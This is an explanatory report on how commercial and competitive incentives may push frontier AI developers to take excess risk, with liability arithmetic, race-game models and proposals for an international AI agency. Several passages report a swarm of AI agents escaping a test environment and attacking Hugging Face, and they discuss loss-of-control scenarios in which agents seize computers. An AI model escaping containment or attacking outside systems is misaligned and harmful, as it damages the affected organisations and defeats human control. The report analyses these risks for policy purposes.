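# Economic incentives for reckless AI development and proposals for an international enforcement agency

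## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Critics hold that the money to be made from AI leads these companies to take more risk with other people's safety than society would choose, and that national law alone cannot correct this. They want states to create an international body ("the agency") that can inspect developers and enforce safety rules. In public debate, people call such a body a "watchdog", "referee" or "global cop", among other names.

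Some of the critics run AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its competitors might, and all end up with more risk than they would choose together. He published the essay in September 2026, two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Later that month, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway initiated. The signatories ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI.

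### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Early release pays. A developer that brings out a more capable model before its rivals gains revenue, users and investment.
2. Much of the harm would fall on others. If the model does damage, most of the loss lands on people outside the company, and the company does not compensate them.
3. Rivals punish delay. A developer that holds a model back for more testing loses ground to those that do not.
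4. Developers therefore take more risk than society would choose.
5. National rules stop at borders, while AI models and the damage they can do cross them.
6. States therefore need an international body with the power to inspect developers and enforce safety rules.

The claims about early release, about who bears the harm and about rivals are economic because they concern payoffs. Revenues, prices and court awards are relevant evidence for them. In theory, these claims imply that developers take too much risk, but that is also a historical claim, which the conduct of AI companies and of older industries can support or undermine. The claims about borders and about the agency are political. Any one of the six claims could be false even if the others are true.

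There is good testimony that AI could be very lucrative. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports Amodei's view that AI can earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But both figures describe the whole market, and the argument depends on the value of releasing a few months sooner, which could be small even if the market is enormous.

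The premise that outsiders would bear much of the harm is easiest to see in countries that build no frontier models. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) makes this point about Africa and the wider Global South, where most countries only use such models but may carry a disproportionate share of the risk from fraud, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. Even a disaster that killed everyone would fit the premise, since the developer's own people would be a tiny fraction of the dead. The premise fails if courts, insurers or regulators can make developers pay for all the damage they cause.

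Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even developers with real worries about AI fear slowing down, because a competing company or country could get ahead. Common Dreams reported his remarks in *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, had earlier described the same pressure on individuals and governments. It said that researchers fear being scooped, American states drop regulations to attract jobs and tax revenue, and national politicians hesitate to hamper their own firms against China's.

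Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". If it were strong enough, companies would lose ground to rivals for being careless rather than for being slow. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own firm, and he grants that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also asks for legislation, which would be unnecessary if reputation alone were enough.

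One can accept all of this and still deny that developers take too much risk, because society would not choose a risk of zero. A slower industry would also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who expects large medical gains and small dangers may find the present pace about right. Formal models of competition can show when rivalry produces excess risk, but not how much risk is worth taking.

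Governments and commentators support the claim about borders. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed the September call because the risks cross borders, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, argues in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026) that one country's rules are ineffective when start-ups everywhere can use cheap Chinese models. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* raises a related worry that companies will shop between legal regimes until the most permissive rules become the minimum standard for everyone. But a country's laws can sometimes affect companies based elsewhere. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that a group of countries admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet agreed safety requirements,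 as PYMNTS summarised in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A developer that wanted those customers would have to comply wherever it was based.

Finally, states could need to cooperate internationally without needing a new agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. A writer in Just Security replied that the IAEA took about a decade to create, and that setting up a rapid-response network among existing national AI safety institutes was more urgent.

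States may also refuse to support the agency. Gopal and Manjunath's *Can India bell the AI cat?* quotes Donald Trump telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the September call, and Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* that Britain and France were missing too. Such refusals don't show that the agency is unnecessary, but they could prevent it from being created.

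Another objection is that the remedy would itself do harm. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, predicts that heavy safety rules would protect established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply. The claim is about American regulation, but it would apply equally to an international agency whose rules cost a small developer as much as a large one.

### Developers, training runs and release

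A California law of September 2025, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training that materially changes the model. In a training run, software processes a large body of text, images or other examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors.

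Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Regulators like compute thresholds, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer can estimate its compute before it starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶.

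The threshold is imperfect because compute is only a proxy for capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using more compute when they run. California counts the compute used for refinement but not the compute used to run the model. The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, since a fixed number becomes outdated as AI advances.

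"Release" means making a model available to customers or using it inside the company. The term "deploy" in the California law is narrower and covers only models that outsiders can use. California deals with internal use separately, by requiring large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from it. The wider meaning suits the argument better because a developer can profit from a model it never sells, for instance by having it write code for the next one. But the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased research model under test, so an agency that looked only at releases would have acted too late.

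### The harms at issue

External harm is the harm a developer causes to others and does not pay for. Suppose a model causes $1 billion in damage. If $100 million of that falls on the developer, and the developer pays its victims $200 million, the external harm is the remaining $700 million.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as unemployment. Malicious use, or misuse, includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The July attack hurt no one, but Amodei fears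 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could seize computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dispute over an agency is mostly about large-scale misuse and malfunctions. California's lawmakers set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

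### When a risk is reckless

"Reckless" is stronger than "risky" and has a fairly exact meaning in criminal law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Someone who is unaware of the risk but should have noticed it is negligent. Applied to AI, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk that is not justified to those who would bear it.

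A developer that does not know of a risk is therefore not reckless, though it may be negligent. Frontier developers would have trouble claiming ignorance in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If a developer knows in a general way that its model is dangerous but never works out which harms it might cause, the Code's definition does not settle whether that is conscious disregard or carelessness.

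Knowing about a grave risk is not enough to make someone reckless either. The chief drafter of the Code gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation he knows will very likely kill the patient, but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The Hawaii State Legislature explains in its *Commentary on §702-206* that the surgeon is not reckless, because he has a proper purpose. Developers offer a similar defence. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that it should be built carefully.

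The comparison with surgery favours developers less than it first appears to. A surgeon's patient bears the risk but also stands to gain, and can normally refuse. Most of the people a frontier model might harm have had no such choice. The defence also depends on the claim that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing, and if that is false, it loses much of its justification. The Code's drafter admitted that no formula could weigh all this for a jury. In a criminal trial the jury would do so, but no comparable body judges a training run in advance.

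An industry can also run too much risk without any company being reckless. If each developer correctly believes that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone worse, each may have a decent excuse for continuing, but the total risk is still higher than society would choose. The argument for an agency depends only on that excess risk and doesn't require proof that executives are reckless.

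### What "police" can mean

People who call for someone to police AI may have any of four powers in mind. Investigating means finding out after an accident what happened and why. Inspecting means visiting a developer when nothing has gone wrong and examining its records and models to check that it is following the rules. Ordering a stop means halting a training run or blocking a release. Punishing means imposing a penalty for a breach, such as a fine or the loss of trade. National police forces do not hold all of these powers, since courts do the sentencing, but they are backed by a state that does, whereas an international agency has no such state behind it.

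The value of inspection without punishment is disputed. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This objection is strong when a company expects to gain by cheating, but weaker when two rivals would both slow down if each could be sure the other would. Those rivals lack verification, meaning a check based on evidence instead of trust, and an inspector with no power to punish could provide it.

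Public calls for an agency often leave these differences unstated. In September 2026 the news site allAfrica carried an opinion article calling for a "Global AI Cop". The author wants the body to set minimum safety standards, require independent tests, coordinate incident reporting and investigate major failures. He compares it to the IAEA and promises that it would not be an "anti-innovation police force". He mentions no power to halt a training run and no penalty for a company that ignores the standards.

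Other proposals would give an agency more or less power than this. The National University of Singapore (NUS) has published a case for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards, but would not license every model. The September call moves closer to inspection. Its signatories want an institution that would "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, but they do not say what the thresholds are or what those states could then do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, comes closest to proposing a power to stop development. The body he proposed in July 2026, which the Michael Dukakis Institute describes in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.-Led Global AI Watchdog*, would test frontier models before release and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if serious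 dangers emerged. The industry would fund it, and it would answer to the US government.

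## Why early release can pay the developer and cost everyone else

A developer can have a financial reason to release a model too early even if it has no rivals. If only one company in the world built frontier models, it could spend several more months checking a new model for dangers without being overtaken. It might still release the model too soon, because it would get much of the gain from releasing early while most of the possible harm would fall on other people.

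### What a developer gains from speed

The most obvious gain from early release is earlier revenue. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, as The Standard reported in *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. When sales grow by more than $5 billion in three months, a short delay could be expensive, though less so than these figures suggest, because a developer that holds back a new model can keep selling the old one. It loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned during the delay, which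 outsiders cannot see in its accounts.

A developer also has bills to pay whether or not it has a new product to sell. Anthropic charges customers mostly by use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. It warned investors that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. By 30 September it had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

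Speed can also raise a company's valuation, the price investors put on all its shares, which depends mainly on the profits they expect. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO in November 2026 and ended the first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, as Gulf News reported in *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put their stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A higher valuation also lets a company raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller share of itself. To raise $20 billion, a company worth $1 trillion gives up about 2% of itself, while one worth $200 billion gives up nearly a tenth.

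These gains do not require the developer to be profitable. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked documents described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $10 billion, and the costs of running the business exceeded that by $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 and $40 billion more than it takes in during 2027, when it expects revenue of $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

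All of these OpenAI figures are unconfirmed, and the latest come from press reports about an investor presentation and from unnamed people who know the company's finances. Anthropic's figures are firmer because it filed them with the US securities regulator. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, the first time that had happened, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The adjustment arose because Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into shares, and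 the notes rose in value as the company did.

*OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not expect to take in more cash than it spends until 2030, so present profit cannot explain why an early release appeals to the company. Until 2030 it needs investors who believe in the later profits, and impressive new models are a good way to keep them believing.

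On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He has some freedom to keep this promise, because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who control 50.1% of the votes (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). But the founders are also among those who gain most from a higher share price. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company played down to investors both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

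### Why much of the cost falls on others

A court can order a company to pay for the damage it does, but the company cannot pay more than it has. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The IPO and a private sale of shares added about $105 billion, for a total of roughly $237 billion before any later spending. That would pay for most accidents but might not cover the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents, and Anthropic's suppliers would compete with the victims for the same money. Insurance could add to that sum, but Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

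Bankruptcy therefore means a developer can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it causes. A $300 billion disaster and a $3 trillion one would both bankrupt a company with $237 billion, so it has little financial reason to spend money making the larger disaster smaller.

Limited liability also protects shareholders. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors cannot take their houses or other investments. Someone who invests $1 million in a developer gains $9 million if the company's value rises tenfold, and the gain has no upper limit. If the developer's model does $500 billion of damage, the same investor loses $1 million. An investor with small stakes in many companies can treat that as an ordinary business loss.

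Some harms would never reach a court because nobody could trace them. EconoFact notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI was involved in a loss. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email is unlikely to know whether a model wrote it, let alone whose model it was. The developer may have earned money from the fraudster. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. A policy breach doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, but the estimate shows that a developer can collect a misuser's payments before it discovers the misuse.

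Delay also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. An economist makes this point in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* by comparing AI with pollution. If a bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims for bargaining, but a government can step in. Controlling pollution that spreads around the world requires many governments to agree, and if its effects take years to appear, politicians have less reason to act. He thinks AI is harder still to control, because people also disagree about whether the harm is real. Executives also have less reason to care about distant harm. Anthropic's founders must wait up to a year after the IPO before they can sell their shares, which gives them more reason to care about an accident next spring than about one in ten years.

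### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion more by releasing a model early than by waiting, and its users gain $1 billion beyond what they pay. Early release also adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm. The developer could pay $50 billion of that before running out of money.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $2 billion | $3 billion |
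| Loss if the accident happens | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected result | $1.5 billion gain | $2 billion loss |

"Society" here means everyone, including the developer's owners, so its gain is the developer's $2 billion plus the users' $1 billion. The $50 billion in compensation does not reduce society's loss, because it only moves money from the developer to the victims.

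The developer makes money on average from early release as long as the chance of an accident is below 4%, since 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. For society, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.6%. Both gain from early release if the risk is below 0.6%, and both lose if it is above 4%. Between those limits, the developer profits from a release that makes the world worse off on average. This can happen even if the developer is honest and knows the risk exactly.

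### How much liability would correct the incentive

In *AI Safety and Competition*, the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) derived the condition under which a lone developer would make the choice that is best for society. Their model has two periods. The developer can release an AI model in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it. Testing detects an unsafe AI model only some of the time, but never flags a safe one. An unsafe AI model always does harm once it is in use.

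Call the developer's profit *B*, the users' benefit beyond what they pay *C*, the total harm *D*, the developer's liability *L*, and the chance that the model is unsafe *p*. It is easiest to begin with one period and no test. Release is worthwhile for the developer if its expected profit exceeds its expected liability:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

For society, the users' benefit counts as well, and so does all of the harm:

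(1 − *p*) × (*B* + *C*) > *p* × *D*

The two conditions agree for every value of *p* only if the ratio of loss to gain is the same in both, so that *L* / *B* = *D* / (*B* + *C*). Rearranging this gives:

(*D* − *L*) / *L* = *C* / *B*

External harm divided by liability must equal user benefit divided by profit. Adding the second period and the test back into the model does not change this condition, because they change the developer's expected liability and society's expected harm by the same proportion.

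In the worked example, the users' benefit is half the profit, so the external harm should be half the liability. If the total harm is $500 billion, the liability should be about $333 billion, leaving $167 billion as external harm. The developer's limit would then fall from 4% to 0.6%, the same as society's. At the actual liability of $50 billion, the external harm is nine times the liability. (The example is slightly simpler than the economists' model, in which an unsafe product earns no profit, but at a 1% risk this changes the developer's expected gain by only $20 million.)

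The right amount of liability is less than the full $500 billion because the developer does not receive the users' $1 billion. If it had to pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit, its limit would fall to 0.4%, and it would hold back models with a risk of 0.5% that society would be better off having. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend that liability rise with the expected damage, but not that it always equal the damage.

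The developer in the example cannot pay $333 billion, even if a court orders it to. Liability can correct its incentive only if someone else guarantees payment, which is one reason to consider insurance and rules that apply before release.

The economists also assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model after the first period and so prevent any further harm. Releasing a model is then also a way to learn whether it is safe. If the two periods matter equally and a test would catch fewer than half of unsafe models, the economic model implies that delaying release to test is never worthwhile, for the developer or for society. That conclusion depends on being able to undo the release, so it does not apply to every kind of AI accident. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights or reverse deaths. When harm continues after release,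 the case for testing first becomes stronger for both the developer and society, although the formula for the right liability does not change.

### Fear, reputation and the cost of delay

An AI model that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it, so some people doubt that developers have any selfish reason to take such a risk. This objection is strongest when there is only one developer, because that developer cannot claim that somebody else would build the same thing anyway. A reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* asked why a chief executive who valued his own survival, and believed the danger was real and near, would keep spending money on more capable models.

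The objection does not apply to a disaster like the one in the worked example, a cyberattack that cost the world $500 billion. The executives would survive, and those who had already sold some shares would still be rich. Even if the risk is extinction, fear for one's own life is different from concern for everyone's. An executive might accept a 1% chance of death in return for enormous wealth, or for a chance that AI will cure a disease he has. People take dangerous jobs for much less. But he would also be imposing that 1% risk on billions of people who would get a far smaller reward or none.

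A developer who saw a 20% chance that releasing his model would kill him would probably not release it. A lone developer that went ahead with a model that dangerous would more likely be wrong about the risk than indifferent to it. Misjudging a risk is a different problem from imposing it on others, and may need a different remedy. Liability does little to deter a company that sincerely believes nothing will go wrong, but outside experts who test the model might change its mind.

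Reputation could restrain a developer in less extreme cases. Customers may leave after an accident, and Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. The owners could also lose the value of their shares, which is far more than the company's cash. If an accident would make a company worth $1.75 trillion worthless, a 1% chance of it would cost shareholders $17.5 billion on average, far more than the $2 billion gain from early release in the worked example. A developer with a very high valuation may therefore be more cautious than the bankruptcy argument implies.

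For this to work, people must be able to trace the harm to the developer and must then punish it severely. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a serious warning, but it does not seem to have cost the company much. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the quarter of the attack. In November it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), a Russian report. Jacobs puts its March valuation at $852 billion. The attack hurt no one, so this does not show how customers would react to a catastrophe, and OpenAI might have grown faster without it.

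Some of the reputational damage from an accident would also fall on other companies, so a careless developer would not bear all of it. Anthropic told investors that a major accident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Finally, developers do not collect all the benefits of AI either. About 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS, and the rest presumably find it useful, since they keep using it. If these external benefits are large enough, a developer could release too slowly. In the worked example, early release at a 1% risk becomes good for society if users gain more than $3 billion instead of the assumed $1 billion. If they gain $18 billion, the formula gives a liability of $50 billion, which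 the developer can pay. If they gain more than $18 billion, the developer is too cautious.

However, the benefit of releasing a model early is only what people gain from having it several months sooner, which is much smaller than what they gain from having it at all. Those months could save many thousands of lives if the model finds a cure for a common cancer, but they are worth much less if it writes slightly better software. An early release could even delay the cure if it caused an accident that led governments to shut down the research.

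## How competition changes the amount of risk taken

A lone developer may release a model too early because it doesn't pay for all the harm the model causes. Competition adds another reason to release early, because a developer that waits may permanently lose customers to a rival. This reason would remain even if every developer paid in full for its own accidents. The lasting gain from releasing first is called the first-mover advantage, and Choi and colleagues identify three sources of it in AI. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can use it to write code for the next one. Customers who have built their work around one model find it hard to switch. If customers could switch easily and rivals could copy a new model within weeks, developers would have much less reason to hurry.

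### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to finish testing or rush the release. In this example, which uses invented numbers, customers will spend $20 billion, and the companies split it equally if they release at the same time. If only one rushes, it gets $15 billion and the other gets $5 billion. Every rushed model also costs each company $2 billion on average, because an accident could frighten customers away from the whole industry.

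| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion | A earns $3 billion, B earns $13 billion |
| A rushes | A earns $13 billion, B earns $3 billion | A earns $6 billion, B earns $6 billion |

If B waits, A earns $13 billion by rushing and $10 billion by waiting. If B rushes, A earns $6 billion by rushing and $3 billion by waiting. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company misjudges the risk.

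Now suppose a company that rushes while the other waits must pay a $4 billion fine. Rushing alone then earns $9 billion instead of $13 billion, and nothing else in the table changes. If A expects B to wait, A now prefers to wait too. But if A expects B to rush, it still prefers to rush, because rushing earns it $6 billion and waiting earns it $3 billion. If both wait or both rush, neither company gains by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are now equilibria. If the fine instead applied to every rushed release, two companies that rushed would earn $2 billion each, and each would do better to wait whatever its rival did.

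It is unclear which table describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. These remarks fit either table, since in both tables the two companies earn more if both wait than if both rush. We can't infer from them what either company would do if it could rush alone in secret.

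### Hostility and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and each can move faster by neglecting safety. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams stop once one succeeds. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

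A simple two-team race shows how enmity works. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe. The team with the higher value of skill minus *s* finishes first. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Team A is 0.2 ahead in skill, and both teams know it. If A chooses *s*, B can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. B wants to do this if

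*s* − 0.2 > (1 − *e*) × *s*

which simplifies to *s* > 0.2 / *e*. So A can stay in front only by keeping its safety level at or below 0.2 / *e*. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), A's limit is 0.2 and its AI has an 80% chance of causing disaster. If *e* is 0.25, the limit rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, A can be completely safe, because B would rather lose than take the risk of overtaking.

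*Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. A team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. This seems to count against having an agency publish each developer's progress, although teams in this model choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to a rival that slows down.

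*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states competing to deploy a technology that endangers both, and accounts for possible hostility between them.

### Racing, waiting and the fear of missing out

In the two-company version of Choi and colleagues' two-period model, competition can cause too much caution as well as too little. A developer that releases in the first period, instead of testing, gets a larger share of the market than a rival that waits. The two AI models may have the same flaws, since developers use similar methods. The economists assume that a first-period release initially loses money on average, so a developer would do it only to gain an advantage or to learn whether its model is safe.

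If tests are perfect, companies learn nothing from an early release, and two companies maximising their joint profit would both wait. Competing companies may both release anyway to avoid losing market share. The head start is most valuable if the rival's model is also safe, since a rival with an unsafe model would have to withdraw and leave the market to the other company. Similar technology therefore makes the race worse, because a developer whose own model is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so expects to face competition.

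The opposite happens if tests are poor and both AI models are certain to share the same flaws. One company's release then reveals whether both models are safe, so each company would prefer that the other take the risk of releasing first. One or both may wait, even though their combined earnings would be higher if both released.

In this economic model, the companies race to the bottom when the chance that an AI model is unsafe is relatively low. At higher levels of risk they wait too long, and at still higher levels neither would release early even without competition. This is reassuring only if developers judge the risk correctly and would have to pay for a large part of the harm.

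Sometimes there are two equilibria, one where both companies release and one where both wait, as in the payoff table after the fine. Choi and colleagues say that fear of missing out drives the race in this case, since each company would wait if it were sure the other would. They recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making developers' technology less alike, but admit that governments have few ways to do either, so they think direct regulation based on risk may be justified.

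### The most eager competitor

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models any number of players who each choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win a prize, but they also raise the risk of crossing an unknown threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. That risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player that is more careful than the others lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore relaxes its restrictions until they match everyone else's.

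In this model, all developers end up taking the same risk, and the developer that most wants to win determines which levels of risk are stable. An agreement among all the others would achieve nothing unless that developer also slowed down.

Polborn's most unusual result concerns the number of players. Let *N* be the number of players and *π* the value of winning to the most eager one, measured so that the loss from a catastrophe is 1. Let *α* measure how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning. His equilibrium condition implies that the pressure to loosen restrictions is

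*α* × (*N* − 1) × *π* / (*N* × (*N* + *π*))

With one player, the pressure is zero. If the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from the catastrophe (*π* = 0.5), the pressure is 0.100 × *α* with two players, 0.095 × *α* with three and 0.043 × *α* with ten. As more players join, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, so players have less reason to take a risk for it.

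Two players produce the most pressure only if *π* is less than 1. If winning is worth three times the loss (*π* = 3), three players produce the most. In general, the pressure is greatest when *N* is close to 1 + √(1 + *π*). If the catastrophe is human extinction, *π* is probably small for most people. If it is only the collapse of the AI industry, *π* could be much larger for a developer that expects to dominate a huge market. Even a small prize can produce extreme recklessness if *α* is high enough, because the player with the strongest technology then almost always wins.

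Polborn later reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), written with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. The paper models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter, and the danger rises.

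Firms in this model may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but can still suffer from a rival's catastrophe. That would explain how an executive could sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up. If one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too. Limiting the firms' compute doesn't always help, because when there are only a few firms, extra resources can make them safer by letting them spend more on safety as well as speed.

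### When fear of disaster restrains both sides

Companies can also watch their rivals and change speed in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at rate *β*.

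Suppose both companies are level with safety research. They can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Pacing avoids the danger, but profits grow more slowly than in a race, by (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*). The companies do better by pacing if the disaster rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time in a race, exceeds this lost growth. (If the danger increases during the race, the economists use an equivalent constant rate.)

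With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the lost growth is 0.5. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Above 1, which is (1 − *g*) × *α*, a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

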